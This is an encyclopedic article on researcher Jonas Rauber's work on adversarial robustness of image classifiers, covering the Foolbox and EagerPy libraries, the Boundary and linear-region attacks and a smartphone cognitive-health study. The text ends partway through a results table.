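# Jonas Rauber: Doctoral Research and Software for Testing Adversarial Robustness

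## Career and the problem he worked on

Jonas Rauber is a machine-learning researcher who took his doctorate at the University of Tübingen. Most of his published work concerns adversarial robustness, which is how well a model, usually an image classifier, keeps giving correct answers when someone makes small, deliberately chosen changes to its input. With Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge he wrote Foolbox, an open-source software library that searches for such changes. His papers date from 2017 to 2020, when researchers proposed many defences against adversarial changes and other researchers soon broke most of them. The guide *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), which Rauber co-wrote, attributes this largely to the difficulty of testing a defence properly.

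### Study and doctorate

Rauber's earliest documented research was in optimisation. His pages at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and ELLIS Tübingen, which carry the same text, describe him as a master's student at Tübingen's Graduate School of Neural Information Processing. He was doing a lab rotation, a short research stay, in the Emmy Noether Group on Probabilistic Numerics, where he worked on probabilistic line searches for stochastic optimisation. A line search decides how far to move once an optimiser has picked a direction. In neural-network training, each measurement of the loss (the number that training tries to lower) is noisy because it comes from a small random batch of data, so a step that looks good may not be. A probabilistic line search accounts for this uncertainty and picks a step that is probably good.

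By 2017 he was affiliated with the university's Centre for Integrative Neuroscience and with the International Max Planck Research School for Intelligent Systems (IMPRS-IS), a doctoral programme. His dissertation, *Advances in Reliably Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness*, is listed under 2021 in the computer science bibliography dblp.

The dblp entry names no supervisor and gives no examination date. Besides the dissertation, it lists twelve papers, counting a preprint and its published version as one. Bethge co-authored nine of them and Brendel eight. Bethge is professor for computational neuroscience and machine learning at Tübingen, according to his lab's page for *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, a 2019 paper by Rauber, Brendel, Bethge and two colleagues. Brendel, who first studied physics and then earned a doctorate in computational neuroscience in Paris,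 joined Bethge's group as a postdoctoral researcher and became a team lead at the Tübingen AI Center in 2018. Bethge probably supervised the thesis, but co-authorship doesn't prove that he was the formal supervisor.

Public bodies and foundations paid for the work. In *Foolbox*, the paper that introduced the software, Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017) thank the Carl Zeiss Foundation, the Bosch Forschungsstiftung, IMPRS-IS and the German Research Foundation, whose grant went to a research centre on robust vision. They also name the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies.

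### Adversarial perturbations and how to measure robustness

An image classifier takes a list of pixel values and outputs a class such as "dog" or "truck". In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that a tiny change to those values, often almost invisible to a person, can change the output. A small change chosen to make the model output a wrong class is called an adversarial perturbation. Testers usually count any class other than the original as wrong, but in a targeted test the model must output a specific wrong class that they chose beforehand.

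"Small" needs a definition too. Write x for the image and δ for the change, with one entry δᵢ for each pixel value. Three measures are common:

- L0 distance: the number of entries δᵢ that are not zero.
- L2 distance: √(Σ δᵢ²), the ordinary Euclidean length of the change.
- L∞ distance: max |δᵢ|, the largest change to any one value.

Which of two changes to an image is smaller can depend on the distance measure. In a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels (784 values), with black as 0 and white as 1, changing a single pixel by 0.4 gives distances of 1 in L0, 0.4 in L2 and 0.4 in L∞. Changing every pixel by 0.04 gives 784 in L0, about 1.1 in L2 and 0.04 in L∞. The second change is ten times smaller by L∞ but larger by L0 and L2. A claim that a model is robust therefore means little unless the reader knows which distance measure was used.

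With a measure d in hand, the minimum perturbation of an image is

ρ(x) = min over δ of d(x, x + δ), such that x + δ is adversarial,

and the robustness of the model is the average of this quantity over many images:

R = ⟨ρ(x)⟩ₓ.

ρ(x) is the distance from the image to the nearest point at which the model's answer becomes wrong. A large R means that this distance is large on average, though some individual images may still be very close to such a point. Rauber, Brendel and Bethge took the definition from Szegedy and colleagues and built Foolbox around it because they considered the minimum perturbation the most comparable measure of robustness.

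An image may have hundreds of thousands of values, and a network is a complicated function of all of them, so finding the smallest adversarial perturbation is, as Rauber and colleagues put it, "close to impossible in any practical setting". Researchers instead use attacks, algorithms that search for a small adversarial perturbation without any guarantee of finding the smallest. Attacks differ in the information about the model they require.

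Gradient-based attacks need the most. They use the gradient ∇ₓL, which records how the loss L changes as each input value changes, and they rely on a linear approximation:

L(x + δ, ℓ) ≈ L(x, ℓ) + δᵀ∇ₓL(x, ℓ),

where ℓ is the correct class. Raising this loss pushes the model away from the right answer. If no value may change by more than ε, the approximation rises most when every value moves by the full ε in the direction of its own gradient's sign. That is the fast gradient sign method, one of the simplest attacks, and Foolbox's version then looks for the smallest ε that flips the answer.

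Score-based attacks use only the model's output scores, such as the probability it assigns to each class, and need no gradients. One such attack sets individual pixels to extreme values, records how far the probability of the correct class drops, and then perturbs the pixels that caused the largest drops.

Decision-based attacks require only the model's final class. The simplest ones add random noise to an image and search for the lowest noise level that changes the class. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge developed the Boundary Attack, which is also decision-based and finds far smaller perturbations than random noise does.

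Every successful attack gives an upper bound on ρ(x). If an attack finds an adversarial image at distance 1.5, then ρ(x) is at most 1.5, but it may be 0.3, in which case the tester has recorded a robustness five times too high. A poor search can therefore make a model look stronger than it is, but never weaker. This also distorts comparisons. If two models have the same true R but one has gradients that mislead the attack, that model will appear more robust, and the tester cannot detect the mistake from the resulting numbers.

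Misleading gradients are a common problem, known as gradient masking. In the extreme case, the gradient at an image is exactly zero. The fast gradient sign method then has no direction in which to change the image, so it fails at every value of ε, even if a decision-based attack would find an adversarial image close by. A defence can cause this without moving the decision boundary (the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes).

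Rauber and his co-authors recommended running as many different attacks as possible and keeping, for each image, the smallest perturbation that any of them finds. Adding an attack can lower this estimate but cannot raise it, so the estimate can only get closer to the true minimum, though the tester still does not know how far away it is. Ten attacks that all depend on the same misleading gradient are little better than one, so it helps to use different kinds.

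*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, a later paper that Brendel co-wrote, offers a way to check whether an attack is too weak to test a defence. The method alters a network slightly so that every input is certain to have an adversarial example, then runs the attack on the altered network. If the attack finds no adversarial example there, it is a bad attack. The original evaluations of eleven out of thirteen published defences failed this test, while the stronger attacks that broke those defences passed it. The sample is small, and the researchers may well have chosen defences already under suspicion, so the share should not be read as a rate for the whole field. It does show that weak attacks, the problem Rauber worked on, were not unusual in published evaluations.

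### People and networks on distorted images

An adversarial attack searches for the most damaging change it can make to an input. Rauber also studied how classifiers cope with image damage that isn't designed to fool them. He was a joint first author of *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme et al., 2018), which compared people with three well-known networks, ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet, on twelve kinds of image manipulation, including noise, blur, rotation and reduced contrast.

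The researchers put much of their effort into making the comparison fair. The networks had learned ImageNet's 1,000 fine categories, including more than a hundred dog breeds, whereas a person shown a dog will just say "dog". So the researchers grouped a subset of these categories into 16 everyday ones and added up each network's probabilities within each group. Observers saw an image for 200 milliseconds, then a noise pattern for another 200, and clicked on one of the 16 categories. The short exposure and the noise were meant to limit feedback processing in the brain, since the networks process an image in a single forward pass. Three people took part in the colour experiment and five or six in each of the others, for a total of 82,880 trials.

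People and networks did about equally well on minor colour changes, such as conversion to greyscale. People were more robust to all the other changes, slightly so for low contrast and much more so for uniform noise, blur and rotation. As images got worse, people's answers stayed spread over the 16 categories, while the networks increasingly chose only a few. Under strong uniform noise, ResNet-152 classified nearly everything as a bottle.

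The team then trained new networks from scratch on distorted images. These networks outperformed people on the distortion they were trained on, but the gain mostly did not carry over to other distortions. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, performed at chance (one in 16, or 6.25%) on uniform noise, although the two look very similar to people. The study had only half a dozen observers, but it ran many trials under controlled laboratory conditions, and a drop to chance level is clear without fine statistics. The result is discouraging for anyone building a defence because it suggests that a network can learn to handle one distortion while learning almost nothing about a similar one.

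Rauber worked on at least one more paper on the subject. The Brendel Group's page on him lists a study of whether a human-like preference for shape makes networks more robust to distortion. The University of Tübingen's Neural Information Processing group, where Geirhos worked on the 2018 study, was still publishing in 2025 and 2026 on how human and machine vision differ.

### Smartphone use and cognitive health

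During an internship at Apple, Rauber, with Emily Fox and Leon Gatys, tried to distinguish people with cognitive impairment from healthy people by their app use alone (*Modeling patterns of smartphone usage and their relationship to cognitive health*, 2019). The data came from an earlier twelve-week study of 113 adults aged 60 to 75, of whom 31 had a clinical diagnosis and 82 were healthy controls. The researchers used only the times when each person opened or closed an app and locked or unlocked the phone. These records included more than 800,000 app launches and 230,000 unlocks.

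Their model first split each person's stream of apps into sessions, each running from one unlock to the next lock. It represented each app by 50 numbers, learned so that apps used in similar contexts got similar numbers, and each session by the average of its apps' numbers. A clustering algorithm then sorted the sessions into types. The model described each person by how many sessions of each type they had per day, and a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, used these counts to produce a score for impairment. The researchers tested the model by training it on 112 people and scoring the one left out, repeating this for all 113.

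The model reached an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.79, which means that a randomly chosen impaired person has a 0.79 probability of scoring higher than a randomly chosen healthy person. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The original study of the same group reached 0.77 with about a thousand hand-made features, including sleep, heart rate and survey answers, but it split the data differently, which may have lowered its result. With so few people, an AUROC near 0.79 has a standard error of roughly 0.05, so a gap of 0.02 is no evidence that the newer model is better. The more interesting result is that app use alone did about as well as the much larger set of measurements.

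The sessions seem to matter, since the AUROC fell to 0.75 without them, though that is a modest drop on this sample. It fell to 0.69 when the researchers shuffled which app had which 50 numbers. An app's effect also depended on which other apps were used in the same session. Sessions with Messages alone lowered the score for impairment, while sessions that combined Messages with Mail raised it. The reason is unclear, and very similar sessions led the model to wrongly flag healthy people. All the impaired participants had been diagnosed before the study began, so the result does not show that a phone could detect decline early.

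Rauber and colleagues suggested using neural networks and the time of day in future work. *Deep Learning-Based Detection of Cognitive Impairment from Passive Smartphone Sensing* (2025), by other researchers, applies deep learning to finer behavioural patterns from several domains and cites preliminary findings from a study that followed more than 20,000 people for two years.

### After the doctorate

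The available public sources do not show Rauber's current position or any posts he has held since his doctorate in Tübingen. His dblp page, last updated in April 2024, lists no paper later than 2020 apart from his dissertation. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems lists him as an alumnus but does not give his next position. An unofficial, undated copy of his GitHub profile lists the Bethge lab as his only organisation and no employer.

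One later patent connects him with Apple. Patent Leaderboard, a site that compiles US patent data, lists Rauber, Gatys and Fox as inventors of patent 12,164,408, "Device-usage processing for generating inferred user states", granted on 10 December 2024. The names and subject match the 2019 internship project. The grant date doesn't show that he worked at Apple in 2024, because patents often take years to be granted and inventors stay listed after they leave a company.

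## Foolbox and EagerPy: software for comparing models

In 2017 it was hard to run many attacks on the same images and keep the smallest perturbation. Researchers often released no code for their attacks, or released it for only one framework (a library for building neural networks, such as PyTorch or TensorFlow). When an attack had several implementations, they often differed in details, so their results were not directly comparable. Rauber and colleagues wrote Foolbox to solve both problems. Their 2017 paper describes more than 15 attacks that share one interface and work on models from six frameworks.

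### A Foolbox run

The tester first wraps the model in a Foolbox object. This gives every attack the same functions for computing predictions and gradients, whichever framework the model uses. Foolbox also has a wrapper that combines one model's predictions with another's gradients, so a gradient-based attack can run on a model that has no usable gradients.

The tester then chooses a criterion, which defines what counts as an error. By default, any wrong class counts. The tester can instead require one specific wrong class, a low probability for the correct class, or the correct class's absence from the model's top k guesses. A stricter criterion gives larger distances. For example, pushing the correct class out of the top five can never take a smaller change than pushing it out of first place.

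The tester also picks a distance measure. The 2017 version had L0, L∞, the mean absolute distance and the mean squared distance. The mean squared distance is the squared L2 distance divided by the number of values, so for any one image it ranks changes in the same order as L2. Before measuring distance, Foolbox divides each value by the allowed range, so a change of 51 on a scale from 0 to 255 counts the same as 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

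The attack then takes an image and its correct label and returns the adversarial image with the smallest perturbation it found. On request, it returns a fuller record that includes the size of that perturbation. The tester can pass this record to another attack to continue the search.

Under the rules in Foolbox's *FAQ*, an image that the model already gets wrong has distance 0, and a failed attack has infinite distance. A single failed attack makes the mean distance infinite, so a tester needs to use the median or count the failed attacks separately. Leaving them out would be a mistake because it removes the images on which the model was most robust.

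Suppose a tester runs two attacks on three images:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.33 |
| Attack B | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.87 |
| Smaller of the two | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.80 |

Attack B finds smaller changes on average, but attack A finds the smaller change for the first image. Averaging the smaller change for each image gives 0.80, which is lower than either attack's average. This is still only an upper bound on the true average, since both attacks may have missed a closer adversarial image. If the nearest adversarial version of image 2 is at a distance of 0.4, the true average is at most 0.63.

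Later researchers used the same method to grade the attacks. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) tested 102 implementations of gradient-based attacks on nine networks. For each image, the reference was the smallest distance that any attack found. They scored each attack by how close it came to that reference across all perturbation sizes, with 100% for a perfect match. The best attack reached 99.8% in one category and none reached 100%, so combining attacks still helped. The gain over the best attacks was small, but a tester doesn't know in advance which attack will be best on a new model.

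### Step sizes, checklists and version numbers

Most attacks have settings, and a badly chosen setting can make a model look robust. Foolbox's 2017 attacks therefore tuned some settings automatically. According to Foolbox's *Gradient-based attacks* page, the software runs the fast gradient sign method with increasingly large steps until the model makes an error. With 100 evenly spaced step sizes between 0 and 1, it records a distance of 0.04 for an image whose class first changes at 0.034.

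Iterative attacks recompute the gradient after every small step:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + ε · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, ℓ)).

Here too Foolbox searched for the ε that gave the smallest perturbation. For attacks with several settings, it tuned only some of them, because trying every combination would take too long. Users could run most attacks without choosing any settings, and two users who accepted the defaults would at least have run the same test.

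Rauber and colleagues also listed what a published result should state:

- the version number of Foolbox
- the set of images
- the set of attacks
- any setting changed from its default
- the criterion
- the distance measure

A new version of Foolbox can change a model's measured robustness even if the model stays the same. If a release fixes an attack, the distances may fall, and a reader who compares the new figures with old ones for another model will draw the wrong conclusion. The 2017 paper therefore gives the three parts of a version number, such as 3.2.1, fixed meanings. The first goes up when existing code that uses Foolbox may stop working. The second goes up for new functions or any change that can affect benchmark results, and the third only for fixes that cannot affect them. Two results are comparable if the first two parts of their version numbers match.

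The project did not always follow this rule. The release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of Foolbox Native* show that version 3.3.1 fixed a "serious" bug in the salt-and-pepper noise attack. Version 3.3.2 added two attacks, and version 3.3.3 fixed an attack named after the Adam optimiser that had not used Adam. Under the 2017 rule, the new attacks required a change to the second part of the version number, and the fixes probably did too, so a careful tester should report all three parts.

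### The 2020 rewrite

The first Foolbox supported many frameworks by passing data through NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical arrays. NumPy runs on a computer's main processor, while neural networks usually run on a graphics processor (GPU). In each step of an iterative attack, the software had to copy the image to the GPU, compute the gradient there, copy the gradient back and update the image on the main processor. Rauber, Bethge and Brendel (2020) explain in *EagerPy* that the copying was slow and that much of the arithmetic ran on the main processor instead of the GPU.

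Writing the attacks separately for each framework would have avoided this, but the group would have had to maintain several copies of every attack. The frameworks differ even in simple things, such as the name of the function that adds up values, which is `sum` in PyTorch and `reduce_sum` in TensorFlow. Gradients are harder to unify because PyTorch stores them on the data object after a backward pass, TensorFlow records operations on a "tape", and JAX turns a function into another function that computes its gradient.

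EagerPy handles these differences with a thin layer of code. It wraps a framework's own array in an EagerPy object, which keeps a reference to the original and passes each operation on to the framework. The data stay on the GPU. For example, the same line, `x.square().sum().sqrt()`, computes the L2 norm of an array from PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX or NumPy. EagerPy then returns the result as an array of the original type.

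Rauber and colleagues adopted JAX's approach to gradients and rebuilt it for PyTorch and TensorFlow. The programmer supplies a function and an input and gets back the function's value and its gradient. For the sum of squares at (1, 2, 3), the value is 14 and the gradient is (2, 4, 6). EagerPy can't supply gradients in NumPy, which doesn't compute them automatically. A large test suite checks that each operation gives consistent results across frameworks.

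EagerPy's name refers to eager execution, in which a framework carries out each operation immediately. Many older frameworks required the user to define the whole calculation before running it. By 2020 both PyTorch and TensorFlow worked eagerly, which made a common layer like EagerPy much easier to write. The group tried the idea in *foolbox-native*, a prototype extension, before making it the basis of Foolbox 3. GUDHI, a library for computational topology, also used EagerPy to offer gradients in three frameworks without duplicating code.

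Rauber, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) describe the resulting version 3 in *Foolbox Native*. They rewrote every attack and gave each one full support for batches. A GPU can apply the same operation to many images at once, so one pass over a batch of 100 images is much faster than 100 separate passes. Version 2 had already introduced batches for almost all attacks, but it still relied on NumPy.

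The way testers use the library also changed. In the example on the project's page, the tester passes in a batch of images and eight limits on the size of the perturbation, from 0 to 1. Foolbox's *Adding Adversarial Attacks* guide lists three results: the attack's raw output, a version kept within each limit, and a table showing which images fooled the model at each limit. The tester can use the table to work out the model's accuracy at each limit. The table's precision depends on the limits chosen. The example has no limit between 0.03 and 0.1, so if an attack with a fixed limit first succeeds on an image at 0.04, the table shows success only at 0.1.

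### How fast it is

Release 3.2.0 added a speed comparison of versions 1, 2 and 3. Rauber and colleagues summarise it on the project's page by calling version 3 "much faster". Other researchers have published timings comparing Foolbox 3 with its rivals.

*Accelerating Adversarial Perturbation by 50% with Semi-backward Propagation* (2022), a paper about speeding up gradient calculations, timed Foolbox and five other libraries on 50 steps of projected gradient descent. This attack takes repeated gradient steps and pulls the image back whenever the change exceeds a limit. The test ran ResNet50 on 16 ImageNet images with one Tesla T4 GPU. Foolbox 3.3.3 took 7.38 seconds on average over ten runs, and the other libraries took between 6.89 and 7.43 seconds.

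So Foolbox was about as fast as libraries written for PyTorch alone. But the test is a poor measure of how much time using NumPy adds, because running such a large network took up nearly all of each step's roughly 150 milliseconds. The 16 images come to roughly 10 megabytes, which a computer can copy to a GPU in a few milliseconds. Copying would take a larger share of the time with a small network.

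*AttackBench* reports less favourable results for some attacks. In its L∞ tests on small CIFAR-10 images, Foolbox's basic iterative method took 692 seconds on an NVIDIA V100 GPU. A very similar attack from the AdvLib library took 282 seconds with almost the same number of passes through the network. The benchmark had to find the smallest perturbation limit at which the attack succeeded on each image, and only AdvLib accepts a different limit for every image in a batch. This probably explains why Foolbox was slower, because another Foolbox attack that needs no preset limit made 923 forward and 923 backward passes in 277 seconds.

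### Clipping-aware rescaling

In *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling*, Rauber and Bethge (2020) solved a smaller problem that affects any test with perturbations of a fixed size. To add noise of L2 length 0.5, for example, a tester scales the noise to that length and adds it to the image. Some pixel values then fall outside the allowed range, and the software clips them to the nearest allowed value. Clipping shortens the noise, so the test is weaker than the tester intended.

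Suppose an "image" has two values, x = (0.9, 0.5), with an allowed range from 0 to 1. The direction of change is (1, 1) and the target length is 0.5. Plain rescaling multiplies the direction by 0.5/√2, or about 0.354, and adds the result to x, which gives (1.254, 0.854). Clipping reduces the first value to 1, so the actual change is (0.1, 0.354), with a length of about 0.37 instead of 0.5.

A larger multiplier η can make up the loss. The first value can rise by only 0.1, so the second has to supply the rest:

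0.1² + η² = 0.25, which gives η ≈ 0.49.

The result is (1, 0.99), at the full distance of 0.5.

With thousands of pixels, nobody knows beforehand which ones will reach the edge of the range. The earlier Foolbox used a binary search, trying one multiplier after another until the length was about right. Rauber and Bethge found an exact method. For L2, the squared length of the clipped change is

Σ min(δᵢ²η², sᵢ²),

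where δᵢ is the direction for pixel i and sᵢ is the room that pixel has before it reaches its limit. Each term grows in proportion to η² until the pixel runs out of room and then stays constant. The total is therefore a chain of straight lines when plotted against η². The algorithm sorts the points at which pixels run out of room, finds the line on which the total reaches the target, and solves for η² there. In the example the total rises at slope 2 until η² = 0.01, where it equals 0.02. It then rises at slope 1 and reaches 0.25 at η² = 0.24.

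The method works for any p-norm with finite p, including L2, but a solution exists only if the pixel values can change enough within their allowed range. In the example, no change along (1, 1) can be longer than 0.51. The calculation is differentiable, so researchers can also use it in training, for instance to teach a network to generate the most harmful noise of a given size. Foolbox added noise attacks with exact rescaling in version 3.1. Random noise is a weak attack, so the correction is unlikely to change the assessment of a serious defence. It is more useful in experiments on human vision, where researchers need to know exactly how strong each distortion was.

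### Comparison with other toolkits

CleverHans, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) and AdverTorch had similar aims to Foolbox. In 2020, Rauber and colleagues wrote that CleverHans was the first library of attacks, and that the original Foolbox was the second and the first to work across frameworks. They also wrote that Foolbox had inspired ART and AdverTorch, and that Foolbox 3 was the first toolbox to be both fast and independent of any one framework.

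They were right that CleverHans came first, and the 2017 Foolbox paper already presents Foolbox as an improvement on it. Whether Foolbox was the first to work across frameworks depends on what counts as working across them. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes CleverHans as running on TensorFlow but having an interface designed to accept models from any framework. The CleverHans developers updated the report after it first appeared in October 2016, so this wording may be newer than Foolbox. In practice, Foolbox's support was broader. A table in *Machine Learning in Python* (2020) lists PyTorch support for Foolbox 2.3.0 and ART 1.1.0 but not for CleverHans 3.0.1.

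In *advertorch v0.1*, Ding, Wang and Jin (2019) cite Foolbox as an existing toolbox and list fast execution in PyTorch among AdverTorch's aims. They wanted this speed partly for adversarial training, in which every training step includes an attack. They also ask users to report the first two parts of the version number along with detailed settings, much as the Foolbox paper had done. They do not say that Foolbox inspired them, but some influence is likely because Ding contributed one change to Foolbox's code.

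Rauber and colleagues give no evidence of influence on ART. They also wrote that ART had the same speed problem as the original Foolbox, but in the 2022 timing test ART took 7.09 seconds, slightly less than Foolbox. ART may have improved in the two years between their claim and the test, and the test was poorly suited to detecting time spent on copying.

Foolbox concentrates on attacks that change a model's input, while AdverTorch also includes defences and robust training. The survey table in *BlackboxBench* (2023) shows that ART also covers poisoning (tampering with training data), extraction (copying a model by querying it) and inference attacks (trying to recover private information). ART is the more complete tool for auditing the security of a whole system.

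How well a library implements its attacks matters more than how many it has. In *AttackBench*, implementations from Foolbox and AdvLib often ranked near the top. Foolbox's version of DDN, an L2 attack, performed about as well as the best one. But Foolbox also produced some of the worst results. Its version of the Brendel-Bethge attack, which comes from Rauber's own group, fooled the CIFAR-10 models on only 38 to 43% of images, even with no limit on distance. A failure rate that high suggests a problem with the code or its starting points rather than with the algorithm. Foolbox's L0 version of another attack, FMN, crashed.

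For the same benchmark, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) reports that an attack called APGD scored 90.9% in AdvLib and 26% in ART on identical CIFAR-10 models. ART restarted the attack five times by default, and AdvLib only once. The benchmark capped the number of passes through the network, and ART's restarts used them up. Without the cap, the gap would probably be smaller. Still, an attack's name is clearly not enough to identify a test, which supports the 2017 advice to publish versions and settings.

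### Releases, maintenance and use

The latest release of Foolbox is 3.3.4, which PyUp dates to 4 March 2024. Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source software, still listed it as the latest in June 2026. Rauber and colleagues say they test with Python 3.8 or newer, PyTorch 1.10.1, TensorFlow 2.6.3 and NumPy 1.18.1. They also list JAX "0.2.517", probably a typo for 0.2.17, the version in the project's test files. All of these are years old. The developers expect newer versions to work in general but do not test them.

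Development of Foolbox has stopped or nearly stopped. In June 2026, Ecosyste.ms counted no code changes, new issues or proposed changes in the preceding year, and 29 issues were open. Rauber is credited with 1,024 of the 1,437 recorded code changes (71%), and Roland Zimmermann with about 200. Rauber published every release up to 3.3.1, and an account that appears to be Zimmermann's published the last three.

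In June 2026, Ecosyste.ms recorded 13,827 monthly downloads of Foolbox, compared with 4,305 in its earlier snapshot, *Foolbox Native*. Such counts include automated installations and vary widely, so they are weak evidence of how many researchers use the library. The project had 2,966 stars on GitHub, about twice the 1,500 that its developers reported in 2020, and 132 public code repositories depended on it.

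SecML, a library for testing the security of machine learning, wraps Foolbox's attacks in its own classes, and *AttackBench* ranks them alongside other implementations. Three *AttackBench* authors, Rony, Maura Pintor and Luca Demetrio, had earlier contributed code to Foolbox. Cinà and colleagues were still presenting the benchmark's results in 2025, which shows that Foolbox remained a reference point in research on testing that year. Download figures show continued use in 2026, but not how much of it was for research. Anyone starting a new evaluation can still use Foolbox, but should check that it works with current framework versions and compare its results with those from a second library.

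## Algorithms that search for the smallest perturbation

The three attacks that Rauber helped to develop between 2017 and 2019 start from an image that the model already gets wrong, often one that looks nothing like the original, and move towards the original while the model stays wrong. Most attacks instead start at the original image and change it until the model makes a mistake. The Boundary Attack needs only the class that the model predicts, the Brendel-Bethge attack needs gradients, and the linear-region attack needs access to the whole network.

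Rauber and Brendel contributed equally to the Boundary Attack paper, and Rauber shared first authorship of the linear-region paper with Francesco Croce. Brendel was the lead author of the third paper, and Rauber was the second of its five authors.

### The Boundary Attack

Masked gradients stop gradient-based attacks, and a little randomness inside the model disrupts attacks that estimate gradients from its scores. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, therefore used only the predicted class, which any useful model must reveal. Earlier attacks of this kind worked only on simple models or simple datasets, or made very visible changes.

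The attack begins with random noise that the model misclassifies. In a targeted test, it begins with any image that the model puts in the target class. Suppose the original image is at (0, 0) and the current one is at (10, 0), so the distance is 10. One step then goes as follows:

1. Move sideways by 1, to (10, 1). The distance is now 10.05.
2. Return to the sphere of radius 10 around the original, at about (9.95, 1.00).
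3. Move inwards by 5%, to about (9.45, 0.95). The distance is now 9.5.

If the model still misclassifies the new image, the attack keeps it. Otherwise it goes back to (10, 0) and tries another sideways direction. For a real image, which has thousands of dimensions, the attack picks this direction at random. It moves sideways because the current image usually lies close to the decision boundary, where a step straight inwards would restore the correct class. Moving along the boundary can lead to a point where the boundary is closer to the original.

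The attack sets its own step sizes. To adjust the sideways step, it also queries the model after the second stage, before moving inwards. If the boundary is nearly flat nearby, about half of these sideways moves should leave the image misclassified. If far fewer do, the steps are too long and the attack shortens them. It adjusts the inward step in a similar way and has converged when that step is close to zero. The result may be only a local minimum. In ten runs on one image, the attack ended at two clearly different perturbations of similar size.

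Brendel and colleagues compared the Boundary Attack with the fast gradient sign method and two stronger gradient-based attacks, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. DeepFool repeatedly treats the model as linear and steps towards the nearest other class. Carlini-Wagner runs an optimiser on a combination of distance and classification error. The tests used 1,000 images each from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), and 250 from ImageNet. The scores below are median squared L2 distances divided by the number of pixel values, so lower is better.

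| Attack | MNIST (×10⁻³) | CIFAR-10 (×10⁻⁶) | VGG-19 (×10⁻⁷) | ResNet-50 (×10⁻⁷) | Inception-v3 (×10⁻⁷) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 42 | 25 | 10 | 10 | 9.7 |
| DeepFool | 4.3 | 5.8 | 1.9 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 2.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 | 2.2 | 0.76 |
| Boundary Attack | 3.6 | 5.6 | 2.9 | 1.0 | 0.65 |

The last three columns are ImageNet networks. The Boundary Attack came first on CIFAR-10 and second everywhere else, which is a strong result for a method that uses no gradients. Squaring also exaggerates the gaps. The Boundary Attack's MNIST score is 64% above Carlini-Wagner's, but its perturbation is only about 28% longer. But the Carlini-Wagner attack ran with its default settings, and tuning might have improved it. In targeted tests, Carlini-Wagner did better on all three networks tried.

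The Boundary Attack needed far more queries than DeepFool or the Carlini-Wagner attack. On ResNet-50, averaged over 20 images, it used 1.2 million forward passes, while DeepFool used about 7 forward and 37 backward passes and Carlini-Wagner used 16,000 of each. The Boundary Attack needs far fewer queries to find a change that people cannot see, but it has to keep running to measure the minimum perturbation.

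The Boundary Attack has an advantage on models with masked gradients. Defensive distillation trains a network with softened outputs and then removes the softening, which pushes the probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the gradient of the usual loss vanishes. The fast gradient sign method failed completely on such networks. Distillation raised the Boundary Attack's score only from 3.6 to 4.2 (×10⁻³) on MNIST, so the defence had hardly moved the boundary. On CIFAR-10 the score rose from 5.6 to 13 (×10⁻⁶), which corresponds to a distance about 1.5 times as long. Brendel and colleagues call the sizes "fairly similar", which understates the CIFAR-10 difference, but the network was still far from robust.

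They also attacked two commercial Clarifai models, one for recognising brands and one for celebrities, using only the name that each model returned. The attack succeeded on the images they show, although most of the changes were much larger than on ImageNet networks and some left slightly visible noise. The team selected the images by hand and reports no success rate, so it is unclear how often the attack works on these models.

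### The linear-region attack

Gradients can be misleading even when a tester knows everything about a network. In *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) used the structure of ReLU networks to avoid gradient descent. A ReLU is a unit that outputs max(0, t), so it passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. As long as no unit switches between these two states, the whole network is an affine function, f(z) = Wz + v. Each pattern of states holds in a flat-sided region of the input space, and together these regions cover the space.

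Inside a region Q, finding the smallest perturbation is a tractable problem. For an image x with correct class c and some wrong class l, the attack solves

min ‖δ‖₂ such that (W_l − W_c)·(x + δ) + v_l − v_c ≥ 0, with x + δ in Q and every pixel between 0 and 1.

The first condition requires the wrong class to score at least as high as the correct one. Suppose an image has two pixels and the formula for this region gives the wrong class a score 2 below the correct one at x. Suppose also that this gap shrinks by 3 per unit increase in the first pixel and by 4 per unit increase in the second. The shortest change that closes the gap is (0.24, 0.32), because 3 × 0.24 + 4 × 0.32 = 2, and its length is 0.4. If adding this change to x gives a point outside Q, the formula no longer describes the network there, and the solver must find the nearest suitable point inside Q.

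Solving this problem for every wrong class in every region would give the exact minimum perturbation, but a network has far too many regions, so the attack samples them. It takes a training image from another class, searches along the line to the original image until it reaches the decision boundary, and solves the problem in the region there. It then picks a random point near the best solution so far, solves the problem in that point's region, and repeats this for 400 or 500 regions from each starting image. This works because the decision boundary continues from one region into the next, so a point closer to the original image is often nearby.

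An earlier version by Croce and Matthias Hein could handle only networks with up to 10,000 units. The new solver ran about a thousand times faster on a GPU and could stop searching a region once it was proven to contain no smaller perturbation. It handled a network with 2.8 million units.

The largest errors it exposed were on an MNIST network trained to resist L∞ changes. The table gives the percentage of 500 test images that the network still classified correctly after each attack, for four limits on the L2 distance. PGD is projected gradient descent, run with 10,000 random restarts.

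| Attack | L2 ≤ 1.0 | L2 ≤ 1.5 | L2 ≤ 2.0 | L2 ≤ 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 94.8 | 93.2 | 91.8 | 90.4 |
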